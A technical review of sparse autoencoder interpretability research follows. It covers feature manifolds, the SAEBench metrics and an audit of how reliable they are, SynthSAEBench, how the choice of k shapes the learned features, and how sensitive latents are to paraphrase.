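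With k fixed, the gain can't come just from hiding more weak responses. But part of it could come from a different distribution of firings among latents, as in OpenAI's comparison of top-k with L1 training. Class purity is sensitive to this because ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include only 50 of each class. At k = 32 the average latent fires on 195 images, so at most 26% of its firings can belong to one class, however clear its concept is. A latent that fires less often has a higher limit. Purity is also low for general features, because even a perfect latent for grass would fire on images from many classes.

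Even without a penalty, no more than 200 of the 8,192 latents were dead. The first penalty tended to reduce that number and the second to increase it. Jacquier and colleagues compared their penalties with plain top-k, and Pach and colleagues compared two relatives of top-k, so neither study shows how top-k compares with L1 training on a vision model.

### Are curve detectors separate features?

All these scores treat each latent as a candidate for one feature. That may be the wrong unit for a property that varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve. A network could represent orientations as points on a ring, with similar orientations next to each other. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. In its July 2024 notes, Anthropic points out that one can treat any direction on a manifold as a feature, but that no particular set of directions need be special. If a network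 represented the days of the week continuously, with "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be a reason to treat the whole manifold as one feature.

Suppose the ring is a flat circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. An orientation at 30 degrees needs activations of 0.87 and 0.5. A latent pointing at 30 degrees needs only one activation of 1, which lowers an L1 penalty and lets another latent be active under the top-k rule. With 12 evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the squared error is at most 0.067, and with 24 it is at most 0.017. The autoencoder can therefore keep improving by adding more curve latents, even though the network has only one ring.

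*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports this behaviour in L1-trained autoencoders, which used dozens of latents to cover a circle before the loss stopped improving. In one simulation by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature's strength varied, the autoencoders used about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle.

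The same paper looked for signs of crowding in InceptionV1. In an L1-trained autoencoder for mixed3b with 7,680 latents, a meaningful fraction of the latents had a decoder direction almost identical to another's. These latents could be neighbours on a manifold or duplicates, which L1 doesn't discourage because two identical latents at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Top-k training would discourage duplicates because each would use up one of the k latents allowed to be active, so repeating the measurement with top-k could help distinguish the two explanations.

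*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes three ways autoencoders can represent manifolds. In capture, a small fixed group of latents represents every point, like coordinates. In shattering, different latents cover different regions with almost no overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape. On artificial mixtures of circles, spheres and other known shapes, top-k autoencoders came closest to capture at about k = 4 and did worse with a smaller or larger k.

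Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and found dilution. Averaged over the five types, reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number needed for its dimensions. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat lie at opposite ends of the same manifold. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the latents belong to a single temperature scale. Bhalla and colleagues could identify such groups by measuring which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other, but not by measuring the similarity between decoder directions, as Michaud and colleagues did on mixed3b.

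If mixed3b represents orientation as a ring, the known neurons and Gorton's new latents would be different samples from the same continuous range, and the "missing" curve detectors weren't missing from the network. Gorton's artificial curves still show that the latents respond to orientations between those of the known neurons. But the number of new detectors would depend on the autoencoder's width and sparsity, so it wouldn't be a count of features in InceptionV1. Another training run could produce latents at other orientations and be equally correct.

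Gorton's later work moves towards this view. *Group Crosscoders* cites evidence that the curve detectors form a manifold, and trains a sparse autoencoder variant in which each latent represents a pattern at 16 rotations and their mirror images. Like the shapes they represent, its curve latents match themselves only after a full turn, while a line latent matches itself after half a turn.

However, the ring is probably not a flat circle. Curves in photographs vary in strength, so based on the toy results, a flat circle should have produced about four broad latents. Gorton's early autoencoder instead had some latents that closely matched individual curve neurons and others that filled gaps between them. One explanation is that the ring bends through many dimensions, as it would if different neurons responded in sequence as a curve rotated. Another is that InceptionV1 has separate curve features.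 Bhalla and colleagues' experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't include a vision model.

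## Benchmarks for comparing variants, 2025 and 2026

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used the same conditions to compare seven methods on language models: L1-trained ReLU, p-annealing, gated, JumpReLU, top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They trained over 200 autoencoders, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. Each autoencoder trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with a target L0 between 20 and 640.

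### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench has eight metrics, including loss recovered and unlearning. The unlearning metric tests whether forcing certain latents to negative values makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge. Most of the conclusions about feature quality come from the other six metrics.

Sparse probing tests for known properties, as Gao and colleagues' probes do, but it uses 35 tasks from five datasets and one, two or five latents per task. It picks the latents whose average activation differs most between the task's two classes of text. Gao and colleagues used latent values from before the top-k cut-off, but in sparse probing a latent has to fire to score well.

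The absorption metric keeps the first-letter task but drops the step that removes latents, so it works in every layer and also detects partial absorption. For a word that starts with S, it measures how much of the "starts with S" direction comes from the main latents for S and how much comes from other latents. If the main latents supply 1 unit and the others supply 3, the word scores 0.75. If the main latents supply the full amount, the score is 0.

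In the automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini writes a description of a latent and then uses the description to predict which of 14 passages activate the latent. Ten of the passages are random, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. A score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points better than that.

RAVEL tests whether one can edit a single fact. For example, it copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (the cause score) but still gives French as the language spoken there (the isolation score). The overall score is the average of the two.

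The last two metrics are the removal tests that Stępień and colleagues used for SoftSAE. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) is the cue-removal test. It trains a classifier on male professors and female nurses only, so the classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. It then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of people:

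$$\mathrm{SCR}=\frac{A_{\mathrm{removed}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}{A_{\mathrm{ideal}}-A_{\mathrm{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\mathrm{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If removal raises accuracy from 65% to 80% and the ideal is 95%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the targeted-removal test, uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as dentists and accountants. It sets the latents most important for one class to zero and measures how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is the loss for that class's classifier minus the average loss for the others. If the dentist classifier loses 30 percentage points and the others lose an average of 5, the score is 0.25. Karvonen and colleagues removed 20 latents to get their main results for both tests.

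### The rankings of March 2025

In autoencoders with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK recovered the most loss when fewer than 100 latents were active, followed by top-k, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500 active latents, most of these differences disappeared, though p-annealing and ReLU still recovered less.

Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), despite their mediocre reconstruction. Their lead was clearest with 40 to 200 active latents and often disappeared above 200. The rankings of other methods also varied by metric. For example, gated autoencoders recovered more loss than p-annealing ones but had more absorption.

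ReLU autoencoders did worse than every other method on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and loss recovered. This is broader evidence against L1 training than Gao and colleagues had, because several of these metrics measure something other than reconstruction. But ReLU autoencoders with more than 200 active latents had the best scores on single-latent probing.

Increasing the width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every method. It also increased absorption for every method, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores fell with width for most designs but rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues found the same drawbacks of width in the public Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have up to a million latents. They suspected that wider autoencoders split concepts into too many pieces.

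Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model's smaller size, since it may not represent professions or spelling well enough to test. That is plausible, but the evidence for the advantage still comes from only one layer of one model.

### Repeating the measurements

In May 2026, SAEBench co-author Chanin (2026) tested several of the benchmark's metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The paper examined sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, plus a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. It excluded absorption because that metric diagnoses one specific fault, and it also excluded unlearning.

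Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Any spread in the scores is then noise in the metric. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders evaluated once each have to differ by about

$$t_{0.025,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for estimating $s$ from only five runs.

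| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, ten latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

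For TPP with ten latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. These thresholds also leave out variation between training runs, so a difference between two methods must be larger still to be reliable. However, Karvonen and colleagues advised comparing methods at several values of L0, and noise is less likely to produce a lead that holds across all of them.

Chanin then trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens and evaluated 28 checkpoints of each. Scores for automated interpretability, both versions of probing, and RAVEL overall rose steadily during training. TPP scores rose when the test removed ten latents or fewer, but fell for all four autoencoders when it removed 50 or more. SCR scores with ten latents fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

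Chanin concludes that a score that falls during training measures something other than quality. This isn't quite certain, since absorption could get worse during training and make a concept harder to remove with ten latents. But then SCR would measure one particular fault and still be a poor guide to overall quality.

The third test compared four Matryoshka autoencoders that differed only in how many inner groups each training step used, from one to four. People often use benchmarks to settle small design choices like this. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds. Only seven of the 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise: three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that weren't dead, RAVEL, and 113-dataset probing with one or five latents. Even for single-latent probing, one of those seven, the choice of variant accounted for only 27% of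 the variation in scores. With SCR at ten latents, a different variant scored best with each seed, although that would happen about 38% of the time by chance.

Even the most reliable metric doesn't evaluate the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent added the wrong vector. Its scores on probing and automated interpretability stayed the same, because those metrics use only the encoder. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and its SCR and TPP scores fell to about zero.

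### An artificial network with known features

*SynthSAEBench*, published in February 2026 by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides artificial activations with known features. Researchers can use it to check whether higher scores on the tests above mean better features, which those tests don't show. The benchmark's standard version has 16,384 features with nearly random directions in 768 dimensions. An average input contains 34 of them, and the most common feature is hundreds of times as frequent as the rarest.

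About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one general feature at the top, four more specific ones below it, four below each of those, and so on for three levels. A feature below the top can occur only if its parent does, and two features with the same parent never occur together. The benchmark also adds weak correlations between features.

The autoencoders have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because autoencoders for language models are probably too narrow as well. Two scores measure how well they match the truth. The first is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs every decoder direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_i$, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity:

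$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)}|w_j\cdot d_i|$$

The second treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculates the F1 score of its firings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, with five seeds at each L0 from 15 to 45. They also included Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. Matryoshka matched the true features best on both scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had similar scores. Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but matched the true features poorly.

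A further test reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more. Most methods then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though the features it learned matched the true ones less closely. It was therefore using accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error.

Matryoshka's lead held across different correlations, firing rates and tree depths. However, the data suit the method well. The first group in these Matryoshka autoencoders had 128 latents, one for the top of each tree. The autoencoders also used an auxiliary loss designed for nested groups, which improved their results, especially at low L0. The lead shows that nesting helps when features form hierarchies, but its size may not carry over to a language model.

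L1-trained autoencoders had the highest MCC in one case, when the strength of each feature varied widely from one input to the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why.

Because each training run takes about 20 minutes, the benchmark is also easy to optimise against. In the March 2026 post *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes having the language model Claude search for better designs on its own. Claude raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, about as high as classifiers trained on the true labels, and the best MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes feeds the reconstruction error back through the encoder once to correct the encoder's scores. Making more than about three such corrections increased the variance explained but matched the features less well.

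The MCC may be near its limit. Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the true feature strengths, and its MCC reached only about 0.87. The likely cause is feature hedging, since 12,288 features have no latent of their own. Chanin couldn't confirm the improvements on a language model. The correction step seemed to fail there at its original strength, and at lower strengths its effect couldn't be distinguished from noise in SAEBench. Evaluating one change properly could cost over $1,000 in computing.

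### Checking the metrics against the true features

For the last part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on the SynthSAEBench data, using the same five methods at seven levels of L0. Chanin then built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. A probing task might ask whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether either of two features is. If a metric is valid, autoencoders with higher scores should also match the true features better. These are the rank correlations with MCC, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated:

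| Metric | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|
| Probing for single features, 16 latents | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features, 16 latents | 0.87 |
| TPP, ten latents removed | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.65 |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

Probing for single features had a lower correlation because it was too easy. Almost every autoencoder was over 99% accurate, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

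Chanin also tested a perfect dictionary, whose 4,096 latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features. It scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders on SCR with ten latents, despite that metric's respectable result in this table. One possible reason is that a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a single misleading feature, so removing ten latents also deletes nine that may be useful. This would also explain why SCR gets worse as the test removes more latents. The correlation was also unstable, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variations of the artificial data, though with only five trained autoencoders each time.

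TPP with ten latents was unrelated to MCC, and its correlation with F1 was −0.69. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both removal tests. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so this part of the audit did not cover them.

### Which conclusions survive

| Conclusion from SAEBench | Metrics behind it | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and top-k reconstruct best at low L0 | Loss recovered | Stands |
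| Matryoshka has the least absorption | Absorption | Stands, but not audited |
| Matryoshka is best for editing single facts | RAVEL | Stands for the widths tested |
| Matryoshka is best at single-latent probing | Five-dataset probing | Uncertain |
| Matryoshka is best for removing concepts | SCR, TPP | No longer supported |
| ReLU has worse features than newer methods | Absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP | Stands on absorption and RAVEL |
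| ReLU is best at single-latent probing at high L0 | Five-dataset probing | Uncertain |
| Greater width harms most designs | Absorption, SCR | Stands on absorption only |

Matryoshka therefore keeps two of its five wins, and a third is in doubt. The two probing results are uncertain because Karvonen and colleagues found that the methods' scores fell within a narrow range, and single-latent scores on five datasets have to differ by 0.035 to be reliable. The absorption result is the strongest of those that remain, although the metric covers only the spelling of words. The gap that Bussmann and colleagues reported is far too large to dismiss as the kind of noise found in the other metrics, and SynthSAEBench supports it with known hierarchies.

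The evidence that still holds up is more favourable to top-k than the blind ratings of individual latents were. Top-k had less feature absorption than L1 training and did better on RAVEL. Its advantage therefore isn't limited to reconstruction, though neither result shows that its latents are easier to describe.

The audit also weakens some evidence from smaller studies. In Stępień and colleagues' comparison at k = 80, the four methods' targeted-removal scores differed by less than 0.05. Chanin's data put the smallest reliable difference at about 0.06 on a Gemma Scope autoencoder of the same width, so those scores don't separate any of the methods. Chanin and colleagues had been puzzled that cue removal and targeted removal favoured different weightings of the Matryoshka groups, but this disagreement may not need an explanation if neither test tracks quality.

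Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, used only two benchmarks, probing on 113 datasets and RAVEL from SAEBench, with five seeds for each baseline. Their results cast some doubt on Matryoshka's RAVEL lead at larger widths. With 524,288 latents, BatchTopK had the highest RAVEL score of the conventional autoencoders they trained, at 0.748, ahead of Matryoshka. They trained these autoencoders on only 50 million tokens, or about 95 per latent, so longer training might change the order. Increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 524,288 raised single-latent probing accuracy by only about 0.6 percentage points for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Their own method, which has no encoder and adjusts its latents repeatedly for each input, scored 0.827 on RAVEL, higher than both.

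## How the choice of k changes features, 2025 and 2026

In *Sparse but Wrong*, first released in August 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder learns wrong features if k, the number of active latents, is set wrong. Most comparisons of autoencoders treat k as a free choice. A larger k reconstructs the input more closely, a smaller k gives a simpler description, and any fairly small value seems acceptable.

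### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest experiment has five features at right angles to each other. Each is present 40% of the time, so an average input contains two. One of them, the shared feature, tends to occur with each of the other four, which are unrelated to one another. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started an autoencoder at this solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average number of active latents. During training, the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the shared one. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and the latents did not mix features when there was no correlation.

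The autoencoder started from the right answer, so it can't have simply failed to find it. The mixture has a lower reconstruction error. Suppose two features have strength 1, and the autoencoder has a latent for each but may use only one at a time. Latent 1 can point purely along feature 1, or it can mix features 1 and 2 in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with pure latent | Error with mixed latent |
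|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Both features | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The pure latent misses feature 2 completely whenever both features are present. The mixed latent is never exact, but its average error is less than half as large. Feature hedging damages latents in the same way when an autoencoder has too few of them, whereas here there are enough latents but too few can be active at once.

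Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this pressure exists for any number of features. Tilt latent $i$ slightly from its own feature towards another, so that its direction is $(f_i+\varepsilon f_j)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. At $\varepsilon=0$, the slope of the average error is

$$-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but the limit excludes the latent for $j$. The strengths of the two features are $m_i$ and $m_j$. The slope is negative if $A$ ever happens, so a small tilt lowers the error. The tilt does add error on other inputs, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

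The proof assumes an autoencoder without biases and predicts positive mixing between any two features that sometimes occur together. It doesn't explain the negative mixing, or why uncorrelated features stayed separate. The learned baseline in the trained autoencoders probably explains both. The baseline can add back the average amount of the features that the limit cuts, so a latent reduces the error further only by correcting that average, upwards for a positive correlation and downwards for a negative one. Negative mixing may be the more common problem in language models because most topics are unrelated. In the paper's example, a latent for French poetry would include a small negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

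A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations, 11 of them present on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned all 50. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct, so setting L0 too high did less harm than setting it too low.

At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. The true directions reconstructed the input less accurately than the trained autoencoder's mixtures at every L0 below 11. The low reconstruction error of top-k methods at small k is therefore poor evidence that their features are better.

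Wrong features learned when L0 is too low are also hard to correct by raising it later. Autoencoders whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones. Makhzani and Frey had also started with a large k and lowered it, but did so to prevent dead units.

### Looking for the right number

Nobody knows how many features a real network uses on an average input, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their decoder directions become more alike. The measure is the average similarity over all pairs of the $n$ latents:

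$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(W_{\mathrm{dec},i},W_{\mathrm{dec},j})\big|$$

For example, two latents for unrelated features have a similarity of 0. If each also contains 0.3 of a third feature, the similarity rises to 0.09. In the experiment with 50 features, the measure was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's method for choosing k requires training autoencoders at several values of k and comparing them, which brings back the kind of search that top-k was supposed to remove. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

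They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two real models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama curve had a clear minimum. The curve for layer 5 of Gemma rose steeply at low L0 but was almost flat over a wide range of higher values, so its minimum means little. Both curves began to rise steeply just below an L0 of about 200. Accuracy on more than 100 probing tasks, with 16 latents per task, also peaked near 200.

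This agreement is useful because probing on many datasets was among the more reliable metrics in Chanin's later audit. But *SynthSAEBench* found that a higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision, so probing accuracy could peak at 200 because the two balance there, even if the latents are purer at another value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend their similarity measure mainly for ruling out values that are much too low.

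By this standard, many public autoencoders have too few active latents. The estimate for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250 active latents, while most of the public autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100. The estimate doesn't apply to InceptionV1, where Bozoukov used k = 32, because the right number depends on the network.

The best L0 also depends on the autoencoder's width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common features. A researcher who changes the width therefore has to choose k again. The paper covers only features that are single directions. If features are curved, there may be no definite best L0.

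Even within one autoencoder, a single k may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed purer than at 200, while others seemed to fire too often, so 750 may be too low for some latents and too high for others. JumpReLU autoencoders, which have a separate threshold for each latent, lost much less probing accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK autoencoders.

Top-AFA, another way of choosing the number of active latents, adds latents for each input until their combined size is close to the input's. In a comparison in *ClasSAE* (2026), it settled at about 1,184 active latents, while the top-k autoencoder had 380. Top-AFA explained 99.1% of the variance, against 97.0% for top-k, but good reconstruction is easy with many active latents.

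### Latents that miss similar texts

Raising k may also make latents less reliable in another way. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduced a test of whether a latent fires on new texts that resemble its examples. A language model reads 15 examples and writes ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fires. The method needs no written description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the score.

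In a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a million latents, most latents scored well, but some that were easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. In a blind check, people judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged 83% of real examples the same way, so the latents had failed to fire on texts that should have activated them.

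Tian and colleagues applied the test to the SAEBench autoencoders and found that L1-trained ones had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on Pythia-160M. This gives some support to the newer training methods, but the results were too noisy to rank them. Sensitivity fell with width for every method, including Matryoshka, and generally rose with the number of active latents.

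*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a September 2026 paper by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, reports the opposite effect of k. They used paraphrases of existing texts and defined sensitivity as the chance that a latent active on the original is still active on the paraphrase. To separate the effects of width and k, they trained top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths and three values of k, using three seeds for each. These are the average sensitivities of rare latents, which they define as those active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens:

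| k | Sensitivity, averaged over widths | Width | Sensitivity, averaged over k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 3,072 | 0.575 |
| 64 | 0.591 | 6,144 | 0.589 |
| 128 | 0.497 | 12,288 | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points, while changing the width had little effect. Reconstruction improved as k rose, with squared error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 at a width of 12,288.

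### Crowding at the cut-off

Huang and colleagues trace the losses to latents that only just make the top k. Suppose k = 3 and the five highest scores are 5, 3.1, 2.05, 2.00 and 1.2. If a paraphrase changes the third score to 1.98 and the fourth to 2.03, the third latent switches off, although its score has barely changed. With a larger k, the cut-off falls further down the list, where scores are closer together. The last score kept and the first one cut differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of inputs at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128.

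A latent's margin is the distance between its score and the cut-off. Huang and colleagues sorted the active latents into eight equal groups by margin. Paraphrasing removed 94% of the latents in the group nearest the cut-off and 0.6% of those in the farthest group. In all seven GPT-2 layers they tested, the margin helped predict which latents a paraphrase would remove.

A latent can also switch off without a competing latent taking its place, because its own score falls below zero. The team averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text and ran the autoencoder on that average, although it was trained to reconstruct the vectors of single tokens. On these averages, the lowest of the 128 selected scores was often negative, so the ReLU set it to zero.

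The repair, called pairwise rank stabilization, adds a loss term that uses pairs of texts during training:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{i\in S(x)}\big[\gamma-(a_i(x')-B(x'))\big]_+$$

$S(x)$ is the set of latents active on the original, $a_i(x')$ is a latent's score on the paraphrase, and $B(x')$ is a kind of average of the eight scores just below the paraphrase's cut-off. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. A latent in $S(x)$ adds to the loss unless its score on the paraphrase exceeds $B(x')$ by at least γ = 0.01. Training therefore pushes the latents active on the original above those that just miss the cut-off on the paraphrase.

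On 856 texts not used to choose the settings, the repair raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555 over five seeds. Reconstruction error barely changed, rising from 0.880 to 0.888. The repair changed which latents were selected, but the share of inputs with a tiny gap at the cut-off stayed at 54%. A simpler loss that widened the gap everywhere halved that share, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare latents less sensitive.

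The repair helped much less on other models. It gained 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where rare latents already had a sensitivity of 0.929, and lost 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B, where k was 64 and fewer latents had activations near the cut-off.

Lower sensitivity isn't always a fault. If a paraphrase changes "former secretary of state" to "ex-secretary of state", a latent for the word "former" should switch off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may respond to wording, and they didn't test whether the latents lost in paraphrasing represented concepts that the paraphrase had kept. The test by Tian and colleagues avoids much of this problem because the language model can keep any wording the examples share.

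The sensitivity score of rare latents also falls with more training. At a width of 3,072 and k = 32, it was 0.802 after 200,000 tokens, 0.779 after a million and 0.650 after 10 million. By the standard of Chanin's audit, a score that falls as training continues measures something other than quality. The latents may be becoming more specific, including to particular wording.

The size of k's effect is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports a sensitivity of 0.585 for autoencoders with 12,288 latents and k = 128, but an appendix gives 0.454 for what appears to be the same setting. If the 3×3 runs matched the higher figure, the two smaller values of k would average only 0.56 at that width, and the fall would come entirely from the narrower autoencoders. The latents in the comparison also change with k. With four times as many active latents, the average latent fires four times as often,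 so many that were below the 0.5% limit at k = 32 count as rare at k = 128.

### Activity in a few latents

Chaudhry and colleagues (May 2026) measured how evenly top-k autoencoders use their latents. With 4,096 latents and k = 128 on Pythia-70M, the most active 10% of latents accounted for 86% of the firings. On an average token, about 110 of the 128 active latents came from this group of about 410, and the other 18 came from the remaining 3,700. Latents in the top group fired on roughly 27% of tokens on average.

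Latents that activate this often tend to be hard to interpret, and Anthropic had also found more of them at a larger k in its June 2024 test. Some variation in how often latents activate is natural, however, because some features are far more common than others.

Chaudhry and colleagues describe the busy latents as nearly identical. Their main evidence is the most similar pair of decoder directions in each autoencoder, with a similarity of 0.99 on Pythia and 1.00 on Llama 3.1 8B. One pair from each autoencoder isn't enough to show that the busy latents as a group are redundant.

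Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net, goes back to a penalty:

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda_1\sum_i w_i z_i+\lambda_2\|z\|_2^2$$

The weight $w_i$ is small for latents that were recently active in training and large for inactive ones, which reduces shrinkage in the active latents. The last term penalises the squares of the activations, so it favours spreading activity over similar latents. Replacing one activation of 2 with two activations of 1 lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2.

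With about 128 active latents, the two methods compare as follows:

| Model | Method | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Top-k | 0.904 | 12% |
| Pythia-70M | Adaptive elastic net | 0.854 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top-k | 0.656 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adaptive elastic net | 0.469 | 39% |

On Pythia, the alternative reduced the share of firings from the most active tenth of features from 86% to 48%. Some shrinkage returned, as the overall size of the reconstructions fell from 95% to 88% of the original. Reconstruction worsened modestly on Pythia but severely on Llama.

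The comparison is also unfair to top-k as people normally use it, because the baseline lacked the auxiliary loss and transpose initialisation that OpenAI used to reduce dead latents. Dead latents don't fully explain the concentration, though. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* describes a top-k autoencoder that selected 99.3% of its latents at least once in a million tokens, but selected 75.4% so rarely that they counted as nearly dead.

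The alternative's more even use of latents doesn't prove that it found more features, because its squared penalty could produce the same result by splitting one feature among several similar latents. On Pythia, with about 32 latents active, the 90th percentile of similarity between decoder directions was 0.63 for the alternative and 0.33 for top-k, which gives some reason to suspect splitting. On Llama, top-k had the higher similarity. Chaudhry and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents of either method.

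### Why the tests favour different values

The evidence doesn't point to one value of k, partly because the tests measure different properties:

| Test | Network | Best number of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 16 latents | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | About 200 |
| Probing with one latent (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | 64 to 128 |
| Descriptions made of token patterns (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | Small values |
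| Firing on similar new texts | Gemma 2 2B | High end of the range, about 200 |
| Staying active under paraphrase | GPT-2 small | 32, the lowest in the 3×3 test |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the networks. GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the table, has only 768 dimensions, so 128 active latents may be too many for it but too few for Gemma. The two sensitivity tests also examined very different latents. Tian and colleagues included any latent with at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about 0.001% of tokens, while Huang and colleagues excluded latents below 0.5%.

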